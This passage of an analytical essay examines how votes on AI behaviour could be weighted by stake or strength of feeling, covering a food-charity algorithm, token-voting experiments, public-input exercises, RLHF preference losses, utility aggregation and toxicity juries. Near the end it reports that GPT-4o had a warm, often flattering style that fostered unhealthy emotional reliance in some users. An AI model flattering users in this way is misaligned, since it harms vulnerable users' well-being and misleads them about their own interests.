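| Volunteers | 19% | They have experience of dealing with both donors and recipients | Knowledge |
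| Donors | 11% | They are not involved once the food leaves their doors | Small stake |

None of these reasons is that a group cared more. The reason for giving donors so small a share comes closest to stake, because it makes little difference to a bakery which shelter gets its bread. Fourteen of the fifteen people who proposed shares put donors last or joint last, and the donors themselves agreed. Recipients got their share partly because the scheme fails if they turn the food away, which is a reason to keep them content even if they have little to lose.

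Each group's votes were divided equally among its members, so the three staff members had about 15 votes each, while the other twenty participants had 54 in total, an average of 2.7 each. The staff's 46 percent is not a majority, but it can be enough to win under the Borda rule. In a hypothetical example, the staff favour a nearby pantry, while all the other groups favour a shelter in a poor district, which the staff rank last. First place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0.

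| | Staff's ranking | Everyone else's ranking | Points with the actual shares | Points if each group had 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby pantry | 1st | 2nd | 46 × 2 + 54 × 1 = 146 | 125 |
| Shelter in a poor district | 3rd | 1st | 54 × 2 = 108 | 150 |
| Church kitchen | 2nd | 3rd | 46 × 1 = 46 | 25 |

The staff's average model weighted travel time and the date of the last donation much more heavily than the other factors, while the other groups' models spread weight more evenly. One volunteer, who cared most about poverty, income and access to food, noticed the difference. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had built it together, but she trusted the charity less.

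Knowledge is a weaker reason for extra votes here than it would be if the participants were estimating a fact, such as whether a recipient can store a carload of meat. The main question was how far to put need ahead of convenience, and Lee and colleagues say that there is no fundamentally right balance between efficiency and equity. The staff know better than anyone how a longer drive affects the charity, but that doesn't make them better judges of how much longer a volunteer should drive to reach a poorer neighbourhood. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's objection to Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes applies here too.

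The clients who eat the food had the most at stake but no votes. Lee and colleagues say that recipient organisations often have no reliable contact details for their clients, some of whom lack regular access to email or a phone. The researchers planned to include clients in a later version. Until then, the organisations, which held 24 percent of the votes, could speak for clients only indirectly.

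The study also produced a little evidence about relying on strength of feeling. Staff had assumed that volunteers wanted short journeys above all, but the volunteers' models varied a lot, and some weighted recipients' needs as heavily as travel time. One staff member, wondering how she had got this wrong, said, "I think you end up hearing from the people who care," and compared it to customer service, where people get in touch only to complain.

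### What the algorithm changed

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm, with 23 participants' models, on the records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

| | Dispatchers' choices | Algorithm's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to any one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
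| Inequality (Gini index, from 0 for equal to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance of a delivery | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poorer areas without making drives longer. The simulation did not account for dispatchers overruling the list or organisations refusing the food.

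These results are also weak evidence about the effect of the voting weights, because the researchers didn't test equal votes for every participant or every group. Picking recipients at random was even more equal, with a Gini index of 32, so much of the gain in evenness may come from replacing the dispatchers' habits with almost any consistent procedure. The extra help to poor areas does reflect the participants' views, since random choice would not have favoured those areas. But every group's model favoured recipients in greater need, so a different division of votes might have changed only how much poor areas were favoured.

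### Tokens for a vote on political video

At the charity, participants discussed who should have more votes and why. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, simply assigned some people more, to see what would happen. The issue was how a multimodal model, meaning one that can process images and sound as well as text, should interpret political videos. The researchers recruited 114 people in the United States who already used generative AI and paid them $30 each. Participants considered a six-minute clip from a presidential debate of 2020 and an interpretation of it by OpenAI's model GPT-4. They discussed the interpretation with a chatbot and then with each other, and had 48 hours to vote on what the developers should do next. There were four options:

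- keep the current model
- provide more specific facts
- add a way for users to give feedback that shapes the model
- analyse the speakers' emotions and sentiment

Participants voted by dividing tokens among the options. Under weighted voting, each token counted as one vote, and under quadratic voting, the number of votes was the square root of the number of tokens. Sharma and colleagues tested each method with two token distributions, one in which everybody got the same number and one in which a fifth of the participants got 80 percent of the tokens.

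The researchers call this fifth "early adopters" because of what the split was meant to simulate. They describe no test of how early anyone had taken up AI, how much the model's behaviour would affect them or how strongly they felt about it. They justify the split by saying that some groups benefit disproportionately from AI. That is a good reason to study concentrated power, but it does not show that the early adopters deserved that power.

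With a 20/80 split, each early adopter has 16 times as many tokens as anyone else. Taking square roots reduces this to 4 times as many votes, if everyone divides their tokens in the same proportions. In a group of thirty, six early adopters would then have half the votes instead of 80 percent.

The table shows the average share of their tokens that participants gave to each option and their average satisfaction with the voting process on a scale from 1 to 5.

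| Condition | People | Keep current model | More specific facts | User feedback | Speakers' emotions | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 29 | 8.1% | 43.0% | 15.2% | 26.0% | 3.89 |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 30 | 11.9% | 32.7% | 21.9% | 30.8% | 4.17 |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 27 | 11.9% | 39.4% | 19.0% | 29.3% | 3.96 |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 28 | 14.0% | 40.4% | 18.8% | 24.2% | 3.93 |

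In every row, more facts has the most support, followed by emotions, feedback and no change. (The shares in the first row add up to only about 92 percent, perhaps because some people left tokens unspent.) The largest difference between conditions is in support for more facts, which was 10 points lower when early adopters had extra tokens under quadratic voting. But individuals varied so much that the standard error of this difference is about 7.6 points, so it could easily be chance.

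Sharma and colleagues conclude that the early adopters influenced the outcomes, because the gap between emotions and feedback was narrower under the 20/80 split, but the table cannot show this. By their description, each figure is an average of how individuals divided their tokens, so a person with many tokens counts the same as a person with few. The narrower gap must come from differences in how people divided their tokens, which may only reflect who happened to be in each group. Measuring the effect of the extra tokens would require comparing the vote totals with what they would have been if everyone had the same number of tokens.

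The differences in satisfaction are also small. The highest and lowest group scores are 0.28 apart. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.9, which is plausible on a five-point scale, the standard error of a difference between two groups of this size would be about 0.24. The most satisfied group had unequal tokens, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people object to unequal votes as such.

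Some other survey answers differed more clearly. People with equal tokens were less worried about unexpected outcomes, particularly under quadratic voting, and scored about 0.8 points higher on political equality, a large difference for a scale of this length. The two statements under that heading were that wealthy individuals do not have more political influence than ordinary citizens, and that all ethnic and religious groups have equal political rights. It isn't clear why the number of tokens in an online experiment would change anyone's opinion on either. The survey contained around thirty statements about voting and democracy, so a few striking results could occur by chance.

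### Why the token experiment cannot separate stake from intensity

The experiment varied voting power without tying it to anything about the voters. It can therefore show how people react to a vote with unequal power, but not what would happen if the extra tokens went to the people most affected or to those who cared most.

The equal-token conditions do not measure intensity well either. They show which options a person prefers and by roughly how much, but the whole ballot concerned one model and one kind of video. Someone who watches every debate and someone who never follows politics had the same number of tokens and nothing else to spend them on. Sharma and colleagues write that quadratic voting gave marginalized voices much more influence than one person, one vote would have. But none of the four conditions used one person, one vote, and the researchers do not report whether any marginalized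 group voted differently.

The survey asked people how important politics was in their daily lives, and whether they agreed that "The use case is not relevant to me." The second question is the closest the study came to measuring stake, though people could also find the use case relevant because the subject interested them. People who found it relevant tended to rate the process as more participatory (a correlation of about 0.44). The researchers did not report whether these people spent their tokens differently.

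They also interviewed ten journalists and media specialists, who advised on the choice of video but had no vote on the options. The experts thought a good summary should convey emotion and tell a story, while the public cared more about clear facts. If knowledge had earned extra votes here, as it did at the food charity, the option on emotions might have won.

To separate stake from intensity, researchers could first measure both. A panel could estimate how much an option would change each person's use of the assistant, and each person could report how much she cared. Researchers would then give extra tokens by stake in one group, by intensity in another and equally in a third, and tell everyone the reason for the allocation. The pause on a voice assistant would be a better subject than a presidential debate because it is easier to identify who has more to lose.

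### What Anthropic and OpenAI counted

Anthropic and OpenAI have both consulted the public about their models' behaviour, and neither describes giving anyone extra votes. Anthropic published its results in October 2023, and the full paper is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). According to the summary in *C3AI* (2025), members of the public contributed guidelines for AI behaviour through a voting system, and the organisers selected guidelines by their votes, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on them. None of these steps measures how much a guideline would affect the person voting on it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this a kind of rule by the majority. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. Each person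 ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts, and scored lists of criteria for a good answer. On average, they agreed about 80 percent of the time with the ranking that an AI model derived from the Model Spec. OpenAI's staff then decided which changes to adopt. The company describes the participants by age, gender, race, education and use of AI, but mentions no question about how much a rule would affect them. Frequent use of AI is a poor substitute, since a person can use a chatbot every day and have no stake in how it answers questions about conspiracy theories.

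The survey did record strength of preference, and OpenAI has since used it. In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published a dataset built from the same participants' criteria. Each person had rated criteria such as "stay neutral" from −10 to 10. The sign shows whether the model should do the thing or avoid it, and the size, in their words, "captures how much the participant cares". In their main scoring rule, a criterion that an answer satisfies contributes

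average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

to the answer's score, which they then divide by the highest score possible. If 16 people rate a criterion and the average is 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. If one participant writes a criterion of her own and rates it 10, it also contributes 10, because nobody else saw it. One emphatic person can therefore have as much effect as sixteen moderately keen ones. The formula counts heads to some extent, but it gives a great deal of room to intensity.

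Hitzig and colleagues' method gives no weight to stake. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. A woman who is applying for jobs has more to lose from a helpful answer than a retired man, but if both rate a criterion at 8, their ratings count the same. When the researchers tested their scores on new answers, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 percent of the time. This is evidence that the scores predict preferences, but it doesn't show whether they track anyone's interests. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in public feedback of this kind.

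### Who votes on the weights

The food charity's participants helped to choose the weights of their own votes. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want something similar for AI systems in general. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision. One of its basic requirements is anonymity, which means that the outcome may not depend on who casts which vote. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that this is right for AI, because a system may affect some people more than others, and people affected differently may deserve different consideration. They also note that a system that ignored everyone's wishes would satisfy the requirement.

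They count everyone an AI system affects as a stakeholder, except the company that controls it, which has the final say anyway. At the food charity, the staff had both the largest share of the votes and the final choice. But even a broad definition can miss people. In one of their own examples, a chatbot helps secondary school students find university courses. The stakeholders they list are the education authorities, the parents' associations and eight universities or colleges, each of which wants the chatbot to promote its own agenda. The list omits the students, who might spend years on a course because of the chatbot's answers. If each listed stakeholder had one vote, the universities and colleges would hold eight of the ten.

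Bachmann and colleagues think the right weights may differ between stages of development, such as choosing the training data and deciding whether to release the system. They don't say what the weights should measure. When they discuss fairness over time, they hope for a method that takes "intensities" into account to favour people who are especially affected, which treats caring and being affected as the same thing. They propose that the weights be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers, because they fear that developers could otherwise use technical arguments to override what the public wants.

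Letting people vote on the weights would meet Angell and Huseby's complaint that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weights impose one theory of justice on people who disagree about it. But the votes in that decision need weights too. Suppose the hundred users of the voice assistant have to choose between equal votes and votes weighted by stake, and everyone knows that equal votes would lead to the short pause and weighted votes to the long one. Each person supports the scheme that would give her the pause she prefers.

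| Weights in the vote on the schemes | For equal votes | For votes weighted by stake | Scheme chosen | Resulting pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 90 | 10 | equal votes | short |
| By stake | 90 × 0.5 = 45 | 10 × 5 = 50 | weighted votes | long |

Each scheme wins if users vote with that scheme's weights, so we can't choose between them by checking which one wins under its own weights. A further vote on how to vote on the schemes would divide people in the same way, and so would a vote on that vote.

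Choosing the weights by equal vote does less harm when people settle them for many decisions at once and each person has a lot at stake in some of those decisions. Angell and Huseby's three voters each have one proposal that matters greatly to them, and all three do better with weighted votes, so they would unanimously choose unequal weights in an equal vote. Settling the weights for many decisions at once doesn't help a minority that has more at stake than the majority in nearly every decision, as blind people may have in the design of an assistant that describes images.

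People may also vote on weights less selfishly than they do in the table. The donors at the food charity gave themselves the smallest share. But they had little to lose, and the fifteen participants were on good terms with the charity. A similar vote among companies competing for prominence in a chatbot's answers would probably go differently.

The way of combining proposals matters too. The researchers at the charity took the average, so one person who raised her own group's share from 20 to 100 percent would have raised the final figure by about 5 points. Taking the median, the middle proposal, would limit her influence. The groups' medians might not add up to 100 percent, in which case the organisers would have to rescale them. Bachmann and colleagues suggest using medians to choose the numerical standards that a system must meet before release.

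A council faces the same regress, because someone has to choose its members. A lottery in which everyone has the same chance is another form of equal weighting. If the voice assistant's maker drew twenty council members at random from its hundred users, an average of two would stammer, and about one council in ten would include nobody who did. Reserving seats for people who stammer would prevent that, but the number of seats is again a weight. A council can still improve the decision, because its members have time to hear from the people affected. Some fluent speakers may vote for the long pause once they know how the short one affects others.

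Equal votes do not avoid the problem either, because somebody still has to decide who votes, as in Stockholm's referendum on the congestion tax. The organisers made that decision in each of the exercises described here. Researchers recruited the participants at the charity and in the token experiment, and OpenAI recruited its own survey respondents. Organisers can at least work out the result under several sets of weights before announcing it. If the same option wins under all of them, nobody needs to settle which weights are right. For the pause, equal votes and votes weighted by stake give different answers, so whoever runs the vote has to choose between them and give a reason the losing side could accept.

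## Strength of preference and affected groups in the training of AI models

Developers also combine people's judgments when they train a model, although they rarely call it a vote. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these marks to train a *reward model*, a program that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Comparisons given more weight in the reward model's training therefore have more influence on how the chatbot behaves.

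Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that an annotator prefers A is

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If A leads by 1, it is 73 percent, and if A leads by 3, it is 95 percent. As *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) explains, training looks for scores that keep the following loss small across all the comparisons:

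−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)).

Each comparison enters once, so one that the annotator found obvious counts the same as one that she found almost too close to call.

### What a "much better" is worth

Some developers also ask how much better the preferred answer is. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe a dataset from the chip maker Nvidia in which annotators marked one answer as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other and could not call a tie. These marks have a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. Meta's researchers had introduced one way of using such marks with the Llama 2 models in 2023. They subtract m inside the formula, so that the loss is

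−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer) − m).

This loss is small only if the preferred answer leads by clearly more than the margin m. Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss by m instead:

−m log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)).

Under this "scaled" loss, a "much better" has the same effect as three copies of a "slightly better".

The table compares the three losses when the reward model gives both answers the same score. The "push" of a mark is how fast the loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. The last column is for a hypothetical case where 60 annotators find answer A slightly better and 30 find answer B much better.

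| Loss | Push of one "slightly better" | Push of one "much better" | 60 slight marks for A, 30 strong marks for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.50 | 0.50 | A ahead, 30 to 15 |
| With margin | 0.73 | 0.95 | A ahead, 43.9 to 28.6 |
| Scaled | 0.50 | 1.50 | B ahead, 45 to 30 |

Only the scaled loss lets the thirty outvote the sixty. With a margin loss, a strong mark counts as much as about 1.3 slight ones when the reward model scores the two answers equally. That advantage nearly disappears when the model scores the rejected answer far above the preferred one, because under this loss the gradient from a single mark cannot exceed 1.

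Using strength of preference improved the reward models a little, but only with the scaled loss. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers to each of 2,985 prompts. Models trained with the plain loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5, and a model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7.

In this dataset, however, a passionate minority hardly ever wins. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and Wang and colleagues kept the three marks closest to each other, averaged them and rounded the result. They then dropped pairs whose three marks were more than two steps apart, and pairs whose average rounded to zero. Together, these rules remove every pair whose kept marks point in opposite directions. Suppose three annotators prefer A, with marks of 1, 1 and 2, and a fourth prefers B, with a mark of 3. The researchers would discard the fourth mark as an outlier,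 and A would enter the training data as slightly better. Strength then determines which comparisons count most, but a lone strong objection has no effect. The researchers filtered the marks because annotators differed so much. Agreement on direction and strength was only 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.88 after the filtering.

Later work has kept the idea. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trains with the scaled loss, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats the marks as ordered categories. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses margins in a method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. By default, the method spaces the marks equally, which assumes the step from "slightly better" to "better" is as large as the step from "better" to "much better".

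As with other ratings of strength, annotators may mean different things by "much better." *ResponseRank* (2025) partly avoids this problem by grouping the ratings by annotator, so that each person's strong preferences are compared with their own slight ones. It also tried response time as a sign of strength, but this worked poorly, perhaps because annotators were filling in other ratings at the same time.

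None of these marks measures an annotator's stake. "Much better" describes the distance between two answers, and the annotator's own life is usually the same whichever answer wins. In one example in the Nvidia annotators' guide, an answer is rated "much better" partly because the other failed to label a list with lower-case letters. The mark doesn't quite measure preference intensity either, because someone can find one answer to a stranger's homework question much better than another and not care which one the stranger gets.

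### Adding up people's utilities

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) give each person's preferences a size as well as a direction. They describe every possible answer or action by a list of features, and every person by a list of numbers, or *vector*, that shows how much she values each feature. The model's target is the weighted sum of everyone's vectors. If two people have equal weights, one whose vector is twice as long contributes twice as much to the target.

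Suppose six people use a voice assistant that often has to choose between a patient reply and a hasty one, and equally often between a cheerful reply and a flat one. In this fictional example, one user stammers and values patience at 6 and cheerfulness at 1. The other five value patience at −1, because they dislike waiting, and cheerfulness at 2. The values sum to 6 − 5 = 1 for patience and 1 + 10 = 11 for cheerfulness, so the model with the highest total is always patient and always cheerful.

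Wojtowicz and colleagues calculate what each person gets from a model using an *impact vector*, which records how much more of each feature the model delivers than it would by tossing a coin. When only one of two replies is patient, a coin toss would pick it half the time. An assistant that always picks it delivers half a unit more, and since such choices make up half of all choices, its impact on patience is 0.25. Its impact on cheerfulness is also 0.25. To get a person's benefit, multiply the impact on each feature by how much she values it, then add the results. For the user who stammers, that is 6 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25 = 1.75.

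| How the assistant's behaviour is chosen | Result | Benefit to the user who stammers | Benefit to each of the other five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of honest vectors | patient, cheerful | 1.75 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| Sum, with one of the five tripling her numbers | hasty, cheerful | −1.25 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Majority vote on each choice | hasty, cheerful | −1.25 | 0.75 | 2.5 |

If one of the five claims to care three times as much as she does, the sum for patience becomes 6 − 4 − 3 = −1, so the assistant turns hasty and her true benefit rises from 0.25 to 0.75. A majority vote on each choice uses only the direction of each person's preference, so multiplying all her numbers by any positive number changes nothing. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that people can't gain by misreporting under any rule that uses only direction, as long as an extra vote for an option never makes that option less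 likely.

Ignoring length also discards information about how strongly people care. The vote helps each of the five a little but harms the sixth a lot, so the total benefit falls. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that one family of direction-only rules, which decide each choice as a randomly drawn person would, can lose almost all of the achievable benefit in the worst case. This happens when a small group has a very strong preference and the majority has a weak one in the opposite direction, which is Dahl's intensity problem again.

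Ordinary RLHF comes close to this family. Under certain assumptions, mainly that the training queries resemble those the model later meets, a model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons has the same impact as one that answers each query by drawing an annotator at random and copying her choice. An annotator who picks the patient reply 55 percent of the time contributes a net tenth of a vote for patience, and one who picks it every time contributes a full vote. So even without strength marks, an annotator who chooses consistently has more influence than one who wavers, and an annotator can gain influence, up to one full vote per comparison, by pretending to be more certain than she is.

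The proof also covers unequal weights, which can differ from query to query as long as they don't depend on the preferences people report. If the assistant's maker gives the user who stammers a weight of 6 on choices about patience, she wins by 6 to 5, and none of the other five can reverse the result by exaggerating. This is in effect the weighted majority vote of Brighouse and Fleurbaey, with weights set in advance by stake. Unlike weighting by reported intensity, it doesn't reward people for overstating how much they care. People could still lie about the facts that determine the weights, for example by claiming to stammer.

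### A floor under each person's loss

Another way to protect someone is to set a minimum for her benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues find the model with the highest total benefit among those that leave nobody below a chosen floor. Suppose eight people dislike waiting instead of five. The sum for patience is now 6 − 8 = −2, so without a floor the assistant always gives the hasty reply and the user who stammers has a benefit of −1.25. With a floor of zero, nobody may do worse than under coin tosses, so the assistant has to give the patient reply in about 42 percent of such choices. Her benefit rises to 0, the other eight each drop from 0.75 to about 0.54, and the total falls from 4.75 to 4.33.

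This has the same effect as counting her vector one and a third times, because 6 × 1⅓ = 8, which balances the other eight people. She gets the extra weight only because she would otherwise fall below the floor, and only as much as she needs to reach it. Developers could also set the floor as a share of the best result each person could get, or set one for the average member of a group. A group floor protects individuals less, because large gains for some members can offset losses for others in the average.

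A floor of zero doesn't depend on how strongly a person feels overall, since tripling all her numbers cannot turn a loss into a gain. But people can still have reason to mislead. If the user who stammers hides that she likes a cheerful voice and reports 6 and 0, the assistant has to be patient half the time to keep her reported benefit at zero, and her true benefit is then 0.25.

Whether a loss below the floor is a stake or a frustrated preference depends on what the numbers measure. If they measure how the assistant affects a user's own life, her loss is a stake. But Wojtowicz and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate each person's vector from choices between pairs of options, so a long vector indicates that the person chooses consistently. She may do so because she cares a great deal or only because she pays attention. In their data on kidney patients, people who saw the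 same question again gave a different answer 6.9 percent of the time.

The people who make the choices may also not be the people affected by the results. The four datasets cover which patient should get a kidney, which organisation should get donated food (with choices from participants at the food charity 412 Food Rescue), whom a self-driving car should spare (from the Moral Machine, a large online survey of traffic dilemmas), and which of two chatbot answers is better. A respondent to the kidney questions isn't waiting for one of those kidneys. The fitted model "harms" her when it allocates kidneys differently from how she would. By this measure, the man outraged by other people's horror stories is also harmed, and a floor would protect him, although he has little or nothing at stake unless such wants count as interests of his own.

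### What the four datasets showed

The chatbot data, Community Alignment, contains more than 200,000 judgments from annotators in five countries, of whom Wojtowicz and colleagues used 2,387. They computed each annotator's benefit under the sum of vectors, ordinary RLHF and the rule that follows a randomly drawn person. Under all three, some annotators were worse off than under coin tosses. Guaranteeing every annotator a minimum benefit lowered the average benefit, and higher minimums lowered it further. A few annotators accounted for nearly all of this drop, so including any one of them made the result worse for everyone else.

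The table shows how much of the highest possible total each dataset loses under the random-person rule.

| Dataset | Average gap between majority and minority, in percentage points | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 41 | 41.8% |

The loss is larger where people are more evenly split. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people deciding about kidneys and food donations mostly agree about which features are good but differ in how much weight to give them. Two volunteers at the charity may both favour short journeys and poor districts, yet disagree about a distant shelter in a poor district. This may be why the loss is larger in the food data than in the chatbot data, where people often disagree about the features themselves. Part of each loss comes from the random draw, which sometimes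 follows the minority even when everyone cares equally, so these figures overstate how much is lost by ignoring strength of preference.

The calculations assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the features. Wojtowicz and colleagues checked this by adding squared terms, which clearly improved predictions only for kidneys. When the model with squared terms was the true one, using the simpler model lost at most 4 percent of the benefit. They leave open who should choose the weights and floors, but point out that choosing annotators for RLHF already sets weights.

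### More weight for the people a text is about

Researchers who train programs to detect hateful or abusive text have tried a different basis for extra voice. They usually have several annotators label each text and keep the majority's label. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that this hides the views of groups with few annotators, such as older people, who may see remarks about ageing differently from the mostly younger crowd workers. So if a comment insults a small group, people outside that group usually decide whether it counts as an insult.

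In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the person who deploys a toxicity detector choose whose judgments it follows. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five annotators from a pool of 17,280. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two annotators of the same comment disagreed about 36 percent of the time. They trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate any new comment. The person deploying the detector fills a twelve-seat jury by specifying characteristics such as gender, race or politics. The program draws many matching juries, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and returns the median of those averages.

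The makeup of the jury can depend on the comment. In one design, six seats are fixed and the other six go to women if the comment mentions #metoo, or to Black annotators if it mentions #blm. If women rate a comment 2 and everyone else rates it 0.5, a jury with two women averages 0.75 and the comment stays up. With six women, the average is 1.25 and the comment counts as toxic.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and could analyse the choices of 16. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. These juries reversed an average of 13.6 percent of an ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had already divided annotators. Ten moderators said they gave priority to groups targeted in the sample comments. Asked why some groups should have more or less voice,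 seven mentioned relevant experience or knowledge, six mentioned past harm or marginalisation, and four mentioned that the comments targeted the group. Three mentioned how they expected the group to rate the comments, which is close to choosing voters by how they will vote.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, give two reasons for listening to the group that a text targets. Its members are the people most affected, and they probably know most about the harms the group faces. The first reason concerns stake and the second concerns knowledge, and the two can favour different people. A historian of antisemitism may recognise a coded phrase that many Jewish readers miss, although she may have less at stake. Whose judgment should count also depends on what the label means. If "offensive" means that members of the group find a text offensive, then only their reactions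 determine the correct label.

Fleisig and colleagues replace the user who picks the jurors with a model that predicts which group a text targets. A second model predicts how individual annotators would rate the text, and combining the two gives an estimate of how the targeted people would react. The estimate was off by an average of 0.59 points on the rating scale, compared with 0.76 for a model that ignores who the annotators are. But in a check of 100 comments, the first model identified exactly the right groups only 58 percent of the time and at least partly the right ones 81 percent of the time, so a scheme that relied on it alone would sometimes give the extra voice to the wrong people. Fleisig and colleagues recommend the combined method for spotting texts on which the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority, so that moderators can look at them or ask members of the group.

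Finding out who belongs to a group means asking about race, religion or sexual orientation, which people may have good reason not to reveal. Fleisig and colleagues found that they could predict ratings about as well from three answers as from a full demographic profile. The answers were a person's race, the kinds of social media she uses and whether she thinks toxic posts are a problem. The last, which is an attitude, was the most useful single answer. These answers help predict how someone will rate a comment, but they don't show that the comment affects her.

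Averaging jurors' ratings also brings back strength of feeling. If three jurors rate a comment 4 and nine rate it 0, the average is 1 and the comment counts as toxic, although most jurors see nothing wrong with it. Seats may be assigned by stake, but an emphatic juror still counts for more than a mild one and can gain influence by exaggerating. A yes-or-no vote by the same jurors would remove that advantage, for the reason that Wojtowicz and colleagues give.

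More recent work often groups annotators by their opinions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters them by how much they agree with one another, and cites low agreement in well-known datasets on emotions and hate speech as a reason not to look for a single correct label. Clustering keeps minority views visible, but people who rate alike may have nothing in common with the group that a comment attacks, so it can't replace a judgment about who has the most at stake.

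Even membership of the targeted group is a rough measure. It treats all women as equally affected by a misogynistic comment, whether they never see it or are named in it. It also leaves out the person who wrote the post, who loses something if a platform removes it by mistake. An activist who quotes a slur to condemn it may have as much at stake in the verdict as any reader. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with texts that set two groups against each other, such as a claim that members of one group harm another. Both groups could ask for the extra seats.

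## The withdrawal of GPT-4o: strong attachment against a judgment of users' interests

When a comment attacks a group, its members will usually vote to protect themselves, so giving them extra seats on a jury is likely to serve their interests. Extra voice is harder to justify when the people with the most at stake may want something that harms them. That may have been true of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in 2026. Many users loved its warm and often flattering style, and some of them may have been worse off for it. OpenAI held no vote, but we can work out how one might have gone.

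### Two removals

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days after its launch in May 2024, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the model back for paying subscribers. Free users did not get it back, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that Altman promised to watch how much people used older models before deciding how long to keep them. He also pledged "plenty of notice" before any retirement, according to TechBriefly (2026).

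On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT fifteen days later, on 13 February. The company said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their creative work elsewhere and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people use. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o for seven more weeks inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. Developers could still build it into their own software, though Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 2027 as the end of that access.

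OpenAI's main argument in this announcement was closer to a count of how many people used GPT-4o, and it did not say the model was bad for them. The judgment about users' interests appears in its safety work, where OpenAI had presented GPT-5 in August 2025 as better at avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance".

The 0.1 percent figure is also open to dispute. According to 量子位, protesters objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users could not choose GPT-4o. If, hypothetically, one user in twenty paid for a subscription, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. Neither percentage measures how much each person had to lose.

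### OpenAI's figures on attachment

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) comes closest to a published measure of harmful attachment. The company looked for signs that users were exclusively attached to the model to the detriment of their relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of heightened attachment, and that 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

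These estimates cover users of all ChatGPT models, so they don't show how many GPT-4o users were in trouble. OpenAI also warns that rare conditions are hard to count, because a detector that finds most real cases will also flag many healthy people. Suppose a detector flags 15 in 10,000 users, but wrongly flags one in every thousand healthy users. About ten of the 15 are then false alarms.

OpenAI also asked clinicians to rate answers in difficult conversations, chosen because models often handle them badly. The October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave 42 percent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o where users showed emotional reliance, and 52 percent fewer where they talked about suicide or self-harm. The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o was the riskier model for vulnerable people, but the clinicians did not follow what happened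 to the users who received the answers.

### How strength of feeling reached the company

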